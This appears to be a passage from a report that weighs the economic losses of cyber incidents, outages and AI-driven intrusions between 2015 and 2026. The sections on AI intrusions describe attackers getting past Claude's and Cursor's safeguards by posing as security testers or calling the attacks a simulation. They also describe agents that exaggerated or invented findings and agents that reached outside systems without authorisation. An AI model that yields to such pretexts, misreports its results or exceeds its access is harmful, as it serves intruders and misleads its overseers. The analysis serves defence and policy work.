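A false report that a bank can't repay its depositors can become true if enough of them believe it. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in bonds. It can repay everyone if it has time. But if they all withdraw at once and it has to sell the bonds quickly at 90 per cent of their value, it will be $4.5 million short.

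- If customers withdraw $30 million, the bank pays $10 million in cash and sells bonds worth $22.2 million to raise the other $20 million. It loses $2.2 million and survives.
- If customers withdraw $55 million, it has to sell bonds worth $50 million to raise $45 million. The $5 million loss uses up everything it owned beyond its debts.
- If customers withdraw more than that, the bank can't repay the ones who waited.

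A customer who doubts the rumour may still withdraw, because other customers might believe it. Correcting the rumour later doesn't restore the money the bank lost on its bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in this way in March 2023, although the bad news about it was true. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion for the following morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the government insurance limit and so at risk.

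Over the weekend, the US government guaranteed all the deposits, and customers could use their money on Monday. The damage to other banks lasted longer. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic failed in May. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits, first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its fund $20 billion. It later charged other banks to cover most of the cost. This charge was mainly a transfer between financial institutions, not lost production.

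The run shows how little time officials might have to respond, since customers with banking apps can empty their accounts before anyone has disproved a rumour. It doesn't prove that a false report could destroy a healthy bank. Deposit insurance is the best protection, because insured customers have little reason to withdraw their money even if the rumour is true.

### Attacks on power grids

Hackers have caused at least two blackouts in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected substations at three regional power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. The blackout left about 73 megawatt-hours of electricity undelivered, or 0.015 per cent of Ukraine's daily use. At $6,200 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, the range of prices in the blackout estimates by Lloyd's and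 by Stix and colleagues, the loss was about $0.5 million to $1.1 million.

On 17 December 2016, malware cut off about 200 megawatts at a substation near Kyiv, roughly a fifth of the city's demand, for about an hour. At the same prices, the loss comes to $1.2 million to $3 million. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, about 50,000 times as much electricity goes undelivered.

*Adevărul*'s „Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis, links both attacks to hackers associated with Russian military intelligence. It also describes a 2017 attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attack could have caused a major accident, but the malware unexpectedly triggered a shutdown.

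On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment, and grid operators lost remote contact with the farms. The farms kept generating electricity, and there was no blackout. Security software stopped the malware at the heating plant. Investigators linked the attack to Russian intelligence but disagreed about which agency was responsible.

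CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, suspected that an AI model had written part of one file-deleting program used against a manufacturer in the same campaign, but hackers were writing such programs long before AI could.

Manual control limited the damage in Ukraine, and the farms in Poland could run without the equipment the attackers reached. Neither case resembles the Lloyd's scenario, in which hackers destroy generators that take weeks to replace.

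### Failures that spread through companies

NotPetya, which Dykstra and colleagues call Petya, entered Ukraine through accounting software in June 2017 and spread to companies around the world. A Ukrainian minister estimated that it had wiped about a tenth of the country's computers. Adevărul gives the usual estimate of total damage, about $10 billion, which came from a White House assessment. Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days and lost $200 million to $300 million. Its staff kept much of the business going by hand, and its chairman said shipping volumes fell by only about a fifth.

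On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused a similar failure when it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

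The attack on Colonial Pipeline shows that an intruder can stop a physical system without touching its controls. In May 2021, criminals locked some of the company's office computers and demanded a ransom. As a precaution, the company shut down the pipeline, which normally carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The company paid about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days, but some petrol stations stayed empty for longer.

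The best measurement of a cyberattack's effect on national output comes from an attack on Jaguar Land Rover, a large British carmaker. The company shut down its computer systems at the start of September 2025, and its factories did not begin to reopen until 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

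The Office for National Statistics recorded a 28.6 per cent fall in British vehicle production that September. It first estimated that the fall took 0.17 percentage points off monthly GDP, or about £0.4 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's figure is more than four times as large because it also covers the slow recovery after September, repairs to computer systems, and losses at suppliers and dealers. Some of those losses don't appear in GDP, and others appear only in later months.

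### The supermarket refrigeration attacks

Many supermarkets connect their refrigerators to the internet so that technicians can monitor them remotely. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers used these connections to switch fridges and freezers across France into defrost mode, and some reached 50°C.

In one shop near Bordeaux, the heat set off the sprinklers, which flooded the stock room. The manager told Le Monde that the attack had probably begun at about 11 pm, but staff discovered it only when a delivery driver arrived at 4 am, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. Other shops reported fires. Intruders also used a supplier's monitoring software to reach cold rooms at three French blood service sites. Staff quickly corrected the temperatures and lost no blood products.

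Reports differ on how many French shops the hackers hit:

- B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026) gives the chains' own figures from the first day. They list at least 300 Intermarché or Netto shops, 100 Coopérative U shops and an unspecified number of E. Leclerc shops.
- According to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*, first estimates for the whole country were about 500, and the economy minister later told parliament that the number was about 700.
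- UA.News' *Хакеры атаковали холодильные системы в восьми странах Европы*, a summary of a Fortune article, also gives 700, out of 10,000 French supermarkets.

The count probably rose because more shops reported damage. The first-day figures left out several chains, including Carrefour Market and Monoprix. The best estimate is therefore about 700 supermarkets, or 7 per cent of the French total.

Individual shops lost tens or hundreds of thousands of euros, according to French television reports cited in Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026). Intermarché's chief executive put the national loss at "tens of millions of euros" in a single day. The figures are consistent, since an average loss of €50,000 at 700 shops would total €35 million, or about 0.001 per cent of France's annual output. Most of the loss was ruined food, and customers could still shop at the other 93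 per cent of supermarkets.

#### The second wave

Three weeks later, on the night before 2 November, hackers struck shops in many more countries. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. Other reports add Romania, Greece (a butcher's shop) and Britain (some food suppliers), for a total of twelve. The Finnish retailer Kesko had found strange temperatures in a few shops but had not confirmed an attack.

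The second wave reached more countries than the first but hit far fewer shops. The table combines figures from Khaleej Times' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026), TechCentral.ie, Jyllands-Posten's *Danfoss er igen involveret i cyberangreb* (2026) and Attack of the Fanboy's *Hackers are raising the temperatures in supermarket freezers*.

| Chain | Country | Shops affected |
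|---|---|---|
| Delhaize | Belgium and Luxembourg | About 40 |
| ICA | Sweden | 23 |
| Several companies | Netherlands | At least 17 companies |
| Carrefour | Belgium | About 15 |
| SuperValu | Ireland | 13 |
| Intermarché | Portugal | 7 |
| Coop | Sweden | 6 |
| Spar (Colruyt Group) | Belgium | 5 |

The counts in the table add up to about 126, if each Dutch company had one affected shop. Fortune's figure, as reported by UA.News, is at least 115 for seven countries, excluding Portugal. The table's total without Portugal is 119, which is close to that figure. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because some affected chains gave no number.

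Many of these shops lost little. ICA had to throw food away at only eight of its 23 affected shops. The Greek butcher lost no meat, although a technician needed two hours to regain control of the refrigerator. A London fruit and vegetable wholesaler saved its stock by disconnecting the equipment from the internet. *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*, an Associated Press article in The Korea Times, puts the total cost in the millions of euros.

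Repairs after the first wave may explain why the second was smaller. The Belgian refrigeration group Sabcobel had secured about 90 per cent of its installations since the attack in France, and some of the unsecured ones were in shops hit on 2 November.

#### Old controllers and default passwords

The affected equipment included controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss and the American company Copeland. Danfoss said most of its affected products were too old to receive security updates. It had ended support for one model in 2016 and another in 2021. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said some owners had also connected their controllers directly to the internet without changing the default password.

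Security researchers published flaws in newer Danfoss and Copeland controllers in August 2026, two months before the first attack. Investigators have not confirmed that the hackers used those flaws, and the default passwords may have made them unnecessary.

There is no evidence that the hackers used AI. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said it "wasn't an AI attack". An engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv thought a 15-year-old could have done it. AI might have helped the hackers search the internet for exposed controllers, but ordinary scanning software can do that too. The attacks are better evidence of how much damage simple methods can do when hundreds of shops share the same outdated equipment.

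Nobody has confirmed who was responsible. According to RMF24's *Ataki na systemy chłodnicze w sklepach. Przyznali się do winy, ale*, two Kremlin-linked hacking groups, Z-Pentest and NoName057(16), claimed on Telegram to have stolen passwords from Danfoss's staff and customers. Danfoss found no sign of a break-in to its own systems, and officials thought it too early to confirm that the groups were involved in the attacks. Such groups want publicity and may claim attacks they didn't carry out.

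The security firm Lupovis set up imitation Danfoss controllers and recorded 256 attempted attacks on them between 20 and 30 October. Some came through infrastructure that the firm had previously associated with Russian-linked hackers. This is weak evidence about who attacked the supermarkets, because many groups would have started looking for the same controllers after the news from France.

#### Failures at US military shops

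In late August, before the first French attack, refrigeration failed at six or more US military commissaries, which are grocery shops for service members and their families. Some units were in defrost mode. Army investigators have been working with French police, but nobody has publicly linked the failures to the European attacks or confirmed that hackers caused them. Even if hackers were responsible, they hit grocery shops that do not supply troops in combat.

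### Microsoft, US air travel and Chase

Three large outages began within five days in November 2026. In each case the organisation involved ruled out a cyberattack or found no evidence of one.

Microsoft's email and related services failed on 12 November for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The defect surfaced when three ordinary events coincided: some servers were out of use, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the remaining ones, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers failed, their traffic moved to others and overloaded those too.

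The Microsoft outage reached more than 70 countries. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and US police had trouble processing bail payments. Anderson Economic Group, a US consultancy, puts the loss at about $7 billion, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Spread across 430 million users, that is about $16 each, or a few per cent of what a worker in a rich country produces in a day. The estimate is plausible if most people found other work or caught up later.

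On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures for about four hours. A contractor had been installing a router at a remote site in Arkansas. An undetected fault in a fibre-optic line sent too much traffic through an old copper one, and equipment at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres became unstable. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

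Recovery took much longer than the repair because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days and 1.5 million affected passengers. Not all the cancellations resulted from the stop. If the disruption cost each passenger $500, the total would be $750 million, or about 0.002 per cent of annual US output.

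JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had problems with online banking and payments on 16 November. An FBI official traced the fault to software that the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Customers of other banks also had to wait for payments to or from Chase, but payments were back to normal by evening.

This was much milder than the payment failure that Eisenbach and colleagues modelled. Chase's payments slowed but did not stop altogether, and the other banks' systems kept working.

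### Did hurried security fixes cause the outages?

After the outages, some US officials suggested that AI had caused them indirectly. AI models can find software flaws much faster than people, so organisations have to install many fixes at once, before attackers find the same flaws. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, compares this to a plumber going from one leak a month to a hundred in a day.

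The strongest case is an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. In August, researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. In November, the NSA repaired software that used PHP, and some of its systems failed to restart, which disrupted a classified internal network for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, who blamed the repairs. Sources told Matishak that intelligence work on the Middle East continued unharmed.

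The explanation fits the other outages less well:

| Outage | Immediate cause | Link to hurried security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Repairs to software that used PHP | Well supported |
| Chase | Software released that morning | Possible, but the bank described only a bug |
| Microsoft | Defect in a fix from July 2026 | Weak, because the fix ran for three months without trouble |
| FAA | Router installation | None, as Warner himself accepted |

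*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that banks also accept this explanation. If so, Chase's faulty release may have been a security repair, but the bank's public statements don't confirm this. The Microsoft executive's account in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) doesn't describe the July fix as a security fix, and the company introduced it gradually over several weeks.

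In 2024, before AI was finding large numbers of software flaws, a faulty CrowdStrike security update disrupted thousands of organisations. AI's contribution would be any increase in how often such outages happen. That increase would have to be weighed against the number of attacks prevented by repairing flaws, which nobody can count. Fixing weaknesses within hours, as Peter Haigh advises, would give attackers less time but would also leave less time to test each repair.

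### How the losses compare

These loss estimates are all imprecise. Most come from companies or consultants with incomplete data, and several appeared within days of the event. They also cover different losses. The FDIC's figure is a cost to an insurance fund, while the Cyber Monitoring Centre's includes repairs and lost sales.

Even so, the gap between these losses and the modelled disasters is too large for measurement error to explain. About sixteen attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover in a single year would reduce Britain's annual output by 1 per cent. The failure of a shared supplier is the most plausible cause of a loss that large. But a few decades of records can't rule out a rare event far larger than any recorded so far.

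The shares below compare each loss with a full year's output. A dash means that there is no overall estimate to compare.

| Event | Duration | Loss | Who made the estimate | Share of annual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | About half an hour | 9% fall in share prices, mostly reversed | Market prices | Close to zero |
| False AP tweet, 2013 | About five minutes | $136 billion on paper, reversed | Reuters | Close to zero |
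| Fake Pentagon image, 2023 | Minutes | 0.3% fall in share prices, reversed | Market prices | Close to zero |
| False tariff headline, 2025 | Minutes | Gain of about 7%, reversed | Market prices | Close to zero |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Failed within two days; deposits available after a weekend | $20 billion, mostly a transfer | FDIC | 0.07% (US) |
| Ukraine blackout, 2015 | Up to six hours | $0.5–1.1 million | Calculated from lost electricity | About 0.001% (Ukraine) |
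| Ukraine blackout, 2016 | About one hour | $1.2–3 million | Calculated from lost electricity | 0.001–0.003% (Ukraine) |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ten days to rebuild Maersk's network | $10 billion | White House | 0.01% (world), more in Ukraine |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Five days | $4.4 million ransom; no overall estimate | Colonial Pipeline | – |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Hours to several days | $5.4 billion | Parametrix | 0.02% (US) |
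| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Five weeks without production | £1.9 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre | 0.06% (UK) |
| Polish energy system, 2025 | No power cut | Damaged equipment; no overall estimate | – | – |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | One night | Tens of millions of euros | Intermarché's chief executive | 0.001–0.003% (France) |
| European refrigeration, November 2026 | One night | Millions of euros | Associated Press | Below 0.001% (countries affected) |
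| Microsoft, November 2026 | 24 hours | $7 billion | Anderson Economic Group | 0.006% (world) |
| US flights, November 2026 | Four hours, then three days of cancellations | $750 million | Illustration at $500 a passenger | 0.002% (US) |
| Chase, November 2026 | Less than a day | No overall estimate | – | – |

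## Reported intrusions in which AI did much of the work

Since 2025, spies and criminals have used AI agents to do much of the work of breaking into companies and government offices. Unlike tests on simulated networks, these cases involved attackers with a motive and live targets. Almost all of the confirmed harm has been data theft, and none of the reports includes a figure for lost production.

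### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September, the company discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, while MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, lists only a "likely China nexus".

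Human operators chose the targets and built the software that divided each attack into small tasks for copies of Claude. They got around Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators decided when to move from searching to attacking, whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to take.

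Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It gives two examples of how long each side spent:

| Task | Claude | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At these rates, one person who did nothing but review results could supervise roughly 20 to 30 such tasks at once. In practice the number would be lower, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. A false report about a power station's controls would do more harm to a saboteur with only one chance to shut it down than a wrong password does to a spy, who can try another.

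The 80 to 90 per cent figure covers carrying out the attacks, not choosing the targets or building the software that ran the attacks. Anthropic inferred it from the speed and volume of requests, and doesn't set out the calculation. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers were much more measured about the discovery's importance. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, independent analysts pointed out that the tools were mostly simple and freely available, and that only the coordination and volume were new. Anthropic largely agrees, and in a later review of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, it found that the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do.

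Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring works. But it admits in its report that attackers tricked its model and that the model made things up, which makes the account more believable.

Anthropic doesn't say how much data the group took or what the loss cost the victims. It found signs that the operators had handed continuing access to other teams. An intruder could use such access to disrupt a network later, although Anthropic says the campaign's purpose was to collect intelligence.

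### Criminals and lone hackers

Criminals had started using Claude a few months before the espionage campaign. Al Jazeera (2025) describes an extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies. The criminals directed the break-ins and used Claude to help decide which data to steal, how to word the demands and how much ransom to ask for.

These cases were still unusual. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks hacking groups, concluded in February that 2025 "was not a breakout year" for AI-driven operations and that most uses it had observed were at an early stage. Reports became more frequent over the following months. DCOD's *Cyberattaques* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking amateur who used AI to compromise more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network. The hacker sought passwords and backups, possibly to prepare for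 ransomware attacks.

A criminal group called Aur0ra left one of its servers open to the internet, and Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found 28 of the group's conversations with an AI agent on it. According to KultureGeek's *Des pirates ont utilisé Cursor pour accélérer des attaques au ransomware Aurora*, the conversations took place between 8 April and 21 May 2026, and the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The criminals chose the targets and supplied stolen passwords. The agent explored the networks, looked for more passwords and helped with attempts to take control. ČT24's *Ruští vyděrači obelhali agenta AI. Ten pro ně napadl několik firem* reports that the agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations after the criminals claimed that everything was a simulation.

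The conversations come from the attackers' own server, which makes them useful evidence, though more of what the group attempted than of what it achieved. Reuters identified six of the companies named in the files, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a German maker of garage doors, but couldn't establish whether the group had stolen data or locked files at each one. A second security company, CloudSEK, found more than 20 targeted organisations and signs of access at 17 of them. The two lists may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

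Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a nearly autonomous attack on government systems in July 2026. In about four days, AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 staff records. Tenable sells security software, but the ministry's confirmation makes the evidence stronger than a vendor's word alone. "Nearly autonomous" has no agreed definition, however, so people may have directed the attack as much as they did in the 2025 campaign.

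Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a hacker who sent instructions to a DeepSeek agent through the messaging service Telegram. The agent found targets, fetched attack tools and started attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from attacks that the hacker carried out by hand.

AI developers' own agents also accessed outside systems without authorisation in 2026, including Hugging Face's live systems in July. Woodward and Rogoyski blame that breach on OpenAI's failure to contain the agents it was testing.

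### ARTEX and the FBI's warning

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, free software for testing an organisation's defences. Users describe what they want in plain language, and AI agents turn the request into tasks and carry them out. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

Attackers were using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, by August. On 13 November, the FBI warned of attacks on organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and several other industries. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the FBI's finding that some intruders took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, which lets them control important parts of a network. IBTimes Australia's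 *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) points out that these were the fastest cases.

The long list of industries also shows only which ones attackers targeted. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI didn't name any hospital or government department that attackers had breached with ARTEX. The table uses figures from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) to compare attackers' attempts with their known results.

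| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Confirmed break-ins | Known theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, a US software company | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | – |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 in 14 countries | At least 9 | – |
| Three South Korean banks | 3 | 3 | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
| A South Korean criminal gang | More than 90 | – | About 8.2 million records |

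Attackers are known to have broken into about 7 per cent of the targets in the ConnectWise campaign and less than 5 per cent in Vapor Panda's. The true rates may be higher, because some victims may not have noticed or reported an intrusion. An attacker who can try thousands of targets will break into many of them even at a low success rate.

Some reports confuse attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine says the ConnectWise attack gave access to all 2,250 customers, but IBTimes UK and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) explain that 2,250 is how many customers' systems the attackers tried to sign in to. Similarly, The Vanguard USA (2026) credits Vapor Panda with about 140 breaches in 11 days, while iAfrica reports nine.

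The bank attacks show how much one person might now be able to do. According to *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026), CrowdStrike believes the attacker was probably a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX together with Claude Code. The company has only moderate confidence in this attribution, which is based partly on instructions written in Chinese. The targets were easier to break into because they lacked basic protections such as a second login step. The attacker took customers' personal data, and the reports don't mention missing deposits or interrupted payments.

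#### Which models the attackers used

The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These are cheap and fairly capable, and the FBI saw no sign that they refused requests presented as security tests. Stricter safeguards at American companies would therefore stop only some of the attacks. American developers' reports also miss many cases, because each developer sees only the use of its own models. Anthropic, for example, can see only how people use Claude.

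Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this had little effect because others had already copied it. By early November, researchers could find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate security testers.

Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents at work between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, the agents stole companies' access keys to paid AI models, then used those models to search for more keys at the companies' expense. The cost of an attack measured on a cyber range may therefore overstate what some criminals pay. Amazon couldn't verify what the agents reported achieving on other companies' systems. Given how often Claude exaggerated in 2025, those reports need independent confirmation.

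### Faster attacks, familiar methods

On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about ARTEX and similar tools, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that CISA didn't say how many incidents there were or name the federal agencies. It is therefore unclear whether any of the attacks interrupted a public service.

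CISA explained that these tools let attackers work "at a greater speed and scale", against more organisations and by more routes, but don't change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they look for. Woodward and Rogoyski reached a similar conclusion about earlier campaigns, which relied on unrepaired software, default passwords and exposed services. CISA therefore gives organisations standard advice, which is to connect fewer systems to the internet, repair the most dangerous flaws first and use login methods that resist phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords).

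Familiar methods can do more damage if attackers use them more often. Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that AI agents make it practical to give ordinary organisations the close attention that skilled hackers used to save for valuable targets. If he is right, a small water company can no longer rely on being too obscure to attract that attention. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), he also observes that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline takes an hour.

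A wave of attacks could also keep each victim offline for longer than a single attack would, because specialists who can restore a network are in limited supply. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that response teams built to handle one incident were facing attacks at several sites at once. It drew on a private briefing with more than 800 corporate security chiefs, some of whose organisations had suffered such attacks.

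However, the tools often set off alarms because they send so much traffic. This matters little to a thief who can copy the data and leave within minutes, but it is a much greater problem for a government that has to stay hidden in many power companies' networks until it strikes.

### Extortion attacks since 2020

Individual cases can't show whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. The most useful series comes from Orange Cyberdefense, the security division of the French telecommunications group Orange, which counts cases of cyber extortion. In these, criminals steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times article, gives the figures:

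| Period | Extortion attacks |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 1,500 |
| 2025 | 7,100 |
| January to September 2026 | 7,500 |

The number of active extortion groups rose from 33 to 114 between 2020 and 2025. If attacks continue at the same rate for the rest of 2026, the year's total will be about 10,000, 41 per cent more than in 2025. An increase of that size would not be unusual, as Univers Freebox's *« Don’t Go to the Police »* cites an Orange report that put growth in 2025 at 44.5 per cent. The same report says that the number of victims had tripled since 2020, but the figures in the table imply an almost fivefold rise. Orange may have changed its method or used different periods.

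Antena 3 attributes the long rise to more digital business, more professional criminals and cryptocurrency, which makes ransoms easier to collect. Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, says some of the 2026 attacks may have involved AI tools, but his team found none that AI led from start to finish. The count ended in September, two months after ARTEX's release, so it could reflect little of that tool's effect.

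Orange's finding that AI led none of the attacks deserves some weight because it runs against the company's commercial interest in emphasising AI attacks. In October 2026, Orange agreed to add a cybersecurity model from the French developer Mistral AI to its products, according to CNA's *Orange unit signs deal to Mistral's latest AI cybersecurity model*.

The finding is less conclusive than it sounds because Orange counts only the victims it can observe, such as those that criminals name on their websites. Orange Cyberdefense's *Cyber extortion victims grow by 77%* (2024) estimated that the true number was 50 to 60 per cent higher. Criminals who name a victim also have no reason to explain how they broke in, so Orange could count an attack without knowing that it was run largely by AI.

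Many criminals may not need an advanced agent. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, told the Financial Times that hackers mainly use AI to write and run phishing campaigns. He sees little reason for them to spend money finding new software flaws when they can get in by tricking an employee.

### How much AI added

Investigators rarely estimate what attackers would have achieved without AI, but Eyal Sela, a researcher at Gambit, thought the AI agent might have made Aur0ra's operations 30 to 50 per cent faster. At that rate, a gang that could attack ten companies a month without AI could attack 13 to 15 with it. The gain would be smaller if the gang spent most of its time negotiating ransoms.

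This is far less than the twentyfold or greater increase that Anthropic's examples could suggest. The difference may be partly because Aur0ra's hackers gave the agent short commands, while the spies in the 2025 campaign left Claude working for hours. Neither source compares the same attackers with and without AI, so both figures are rough. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent does not measure added harm, because a skilled team could have done much of the same work more slowly.

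AI may contribute most when the attacker is a beginner. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. If the amateur who compromised 600 firewalls couldn't have done so without AI, the whole attack can be attributed to it. But beginners could already buy stolen passwords and ready-made hacking tools, so even in these cases, estimating AI's contribution requires guessing what the attacker would have done without it.

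### From stolen data to lost output

A company whose data has been copied still has the data and can usually keep working. It may have to pay for repairs and warn its customers, and a competitor that obtains its research may take some of its sales years later. These costs reduce output much less directly than a stopped factory does.

Ransomware is the most direct link between the AI cases and lost output. Aur0ra's program could shut down many of a company's systems at once and lock their files. A ransomware attack can disrupt many companies if the victim is a shared supplier. In December 2023, the criminal group LockBit attacked Coaxis, a French company that runs computer systems for thousands of organisations, including accounting firms. Univers Freebox reports that the attack eventually disrupted almost 350,000 businesses. The first customers regained their data after a week, and rebuilding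 the whole system took about a month. The attack began with a phishing email, and the account doesn't mention AI. A gang that uses AI to attack more companies would be more likely to hit a supplier like Coaxis.

Attacks on industrial equipment have required much more preparation. Stuxnet took years of work and was tested on a physical copy of Iran's centrifuge systems. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the Financial Times that hackers can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents. That could save months of research, but it wouldn't replace a test on real machinery. The refrigeration attacks of 2026 caused visible disruption with no evidence that AI was used, so attackers may not need its help against some equipment.

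Public reports are least informative about the governments best able to plan a long disruption. Outsiders can study a method only after someone has used it, and a government preparing for war has good reason to save its most damaging ones. Hutchins suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their best methods.

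## Cases in which access to AI or foreign technology was cut off

A government can disrupt another country's systems without hacking them if it can order the companies that support them to stop service. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide for more than two weeks. Politicians in allied countries took this as proof that Washington could switch off technology they relied on, although there is little sign that the withdrawal did much economic damage.

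### How dependence becomes leverage

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how the networks that connect the world economy can give one state power over others. Most large banks, for example, use the same messaging system to arrange international payments. A state with legal authority over such a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also monitor what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

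Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to AI, where the hubs are a few companies and the cloud services that run their models. A hub's leverage depends on how easily users can switch to alternatives and how much a cut-off harms the state that orders it, since that state's companies lose customers.

A company that runs an AI model can watch its users without interrupting their access, because people paste source code, contracts and draft policies into the model and the company can keep copies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required customers of that model to let it store their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. The same records would also interest an intelligence agency.

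### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

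On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

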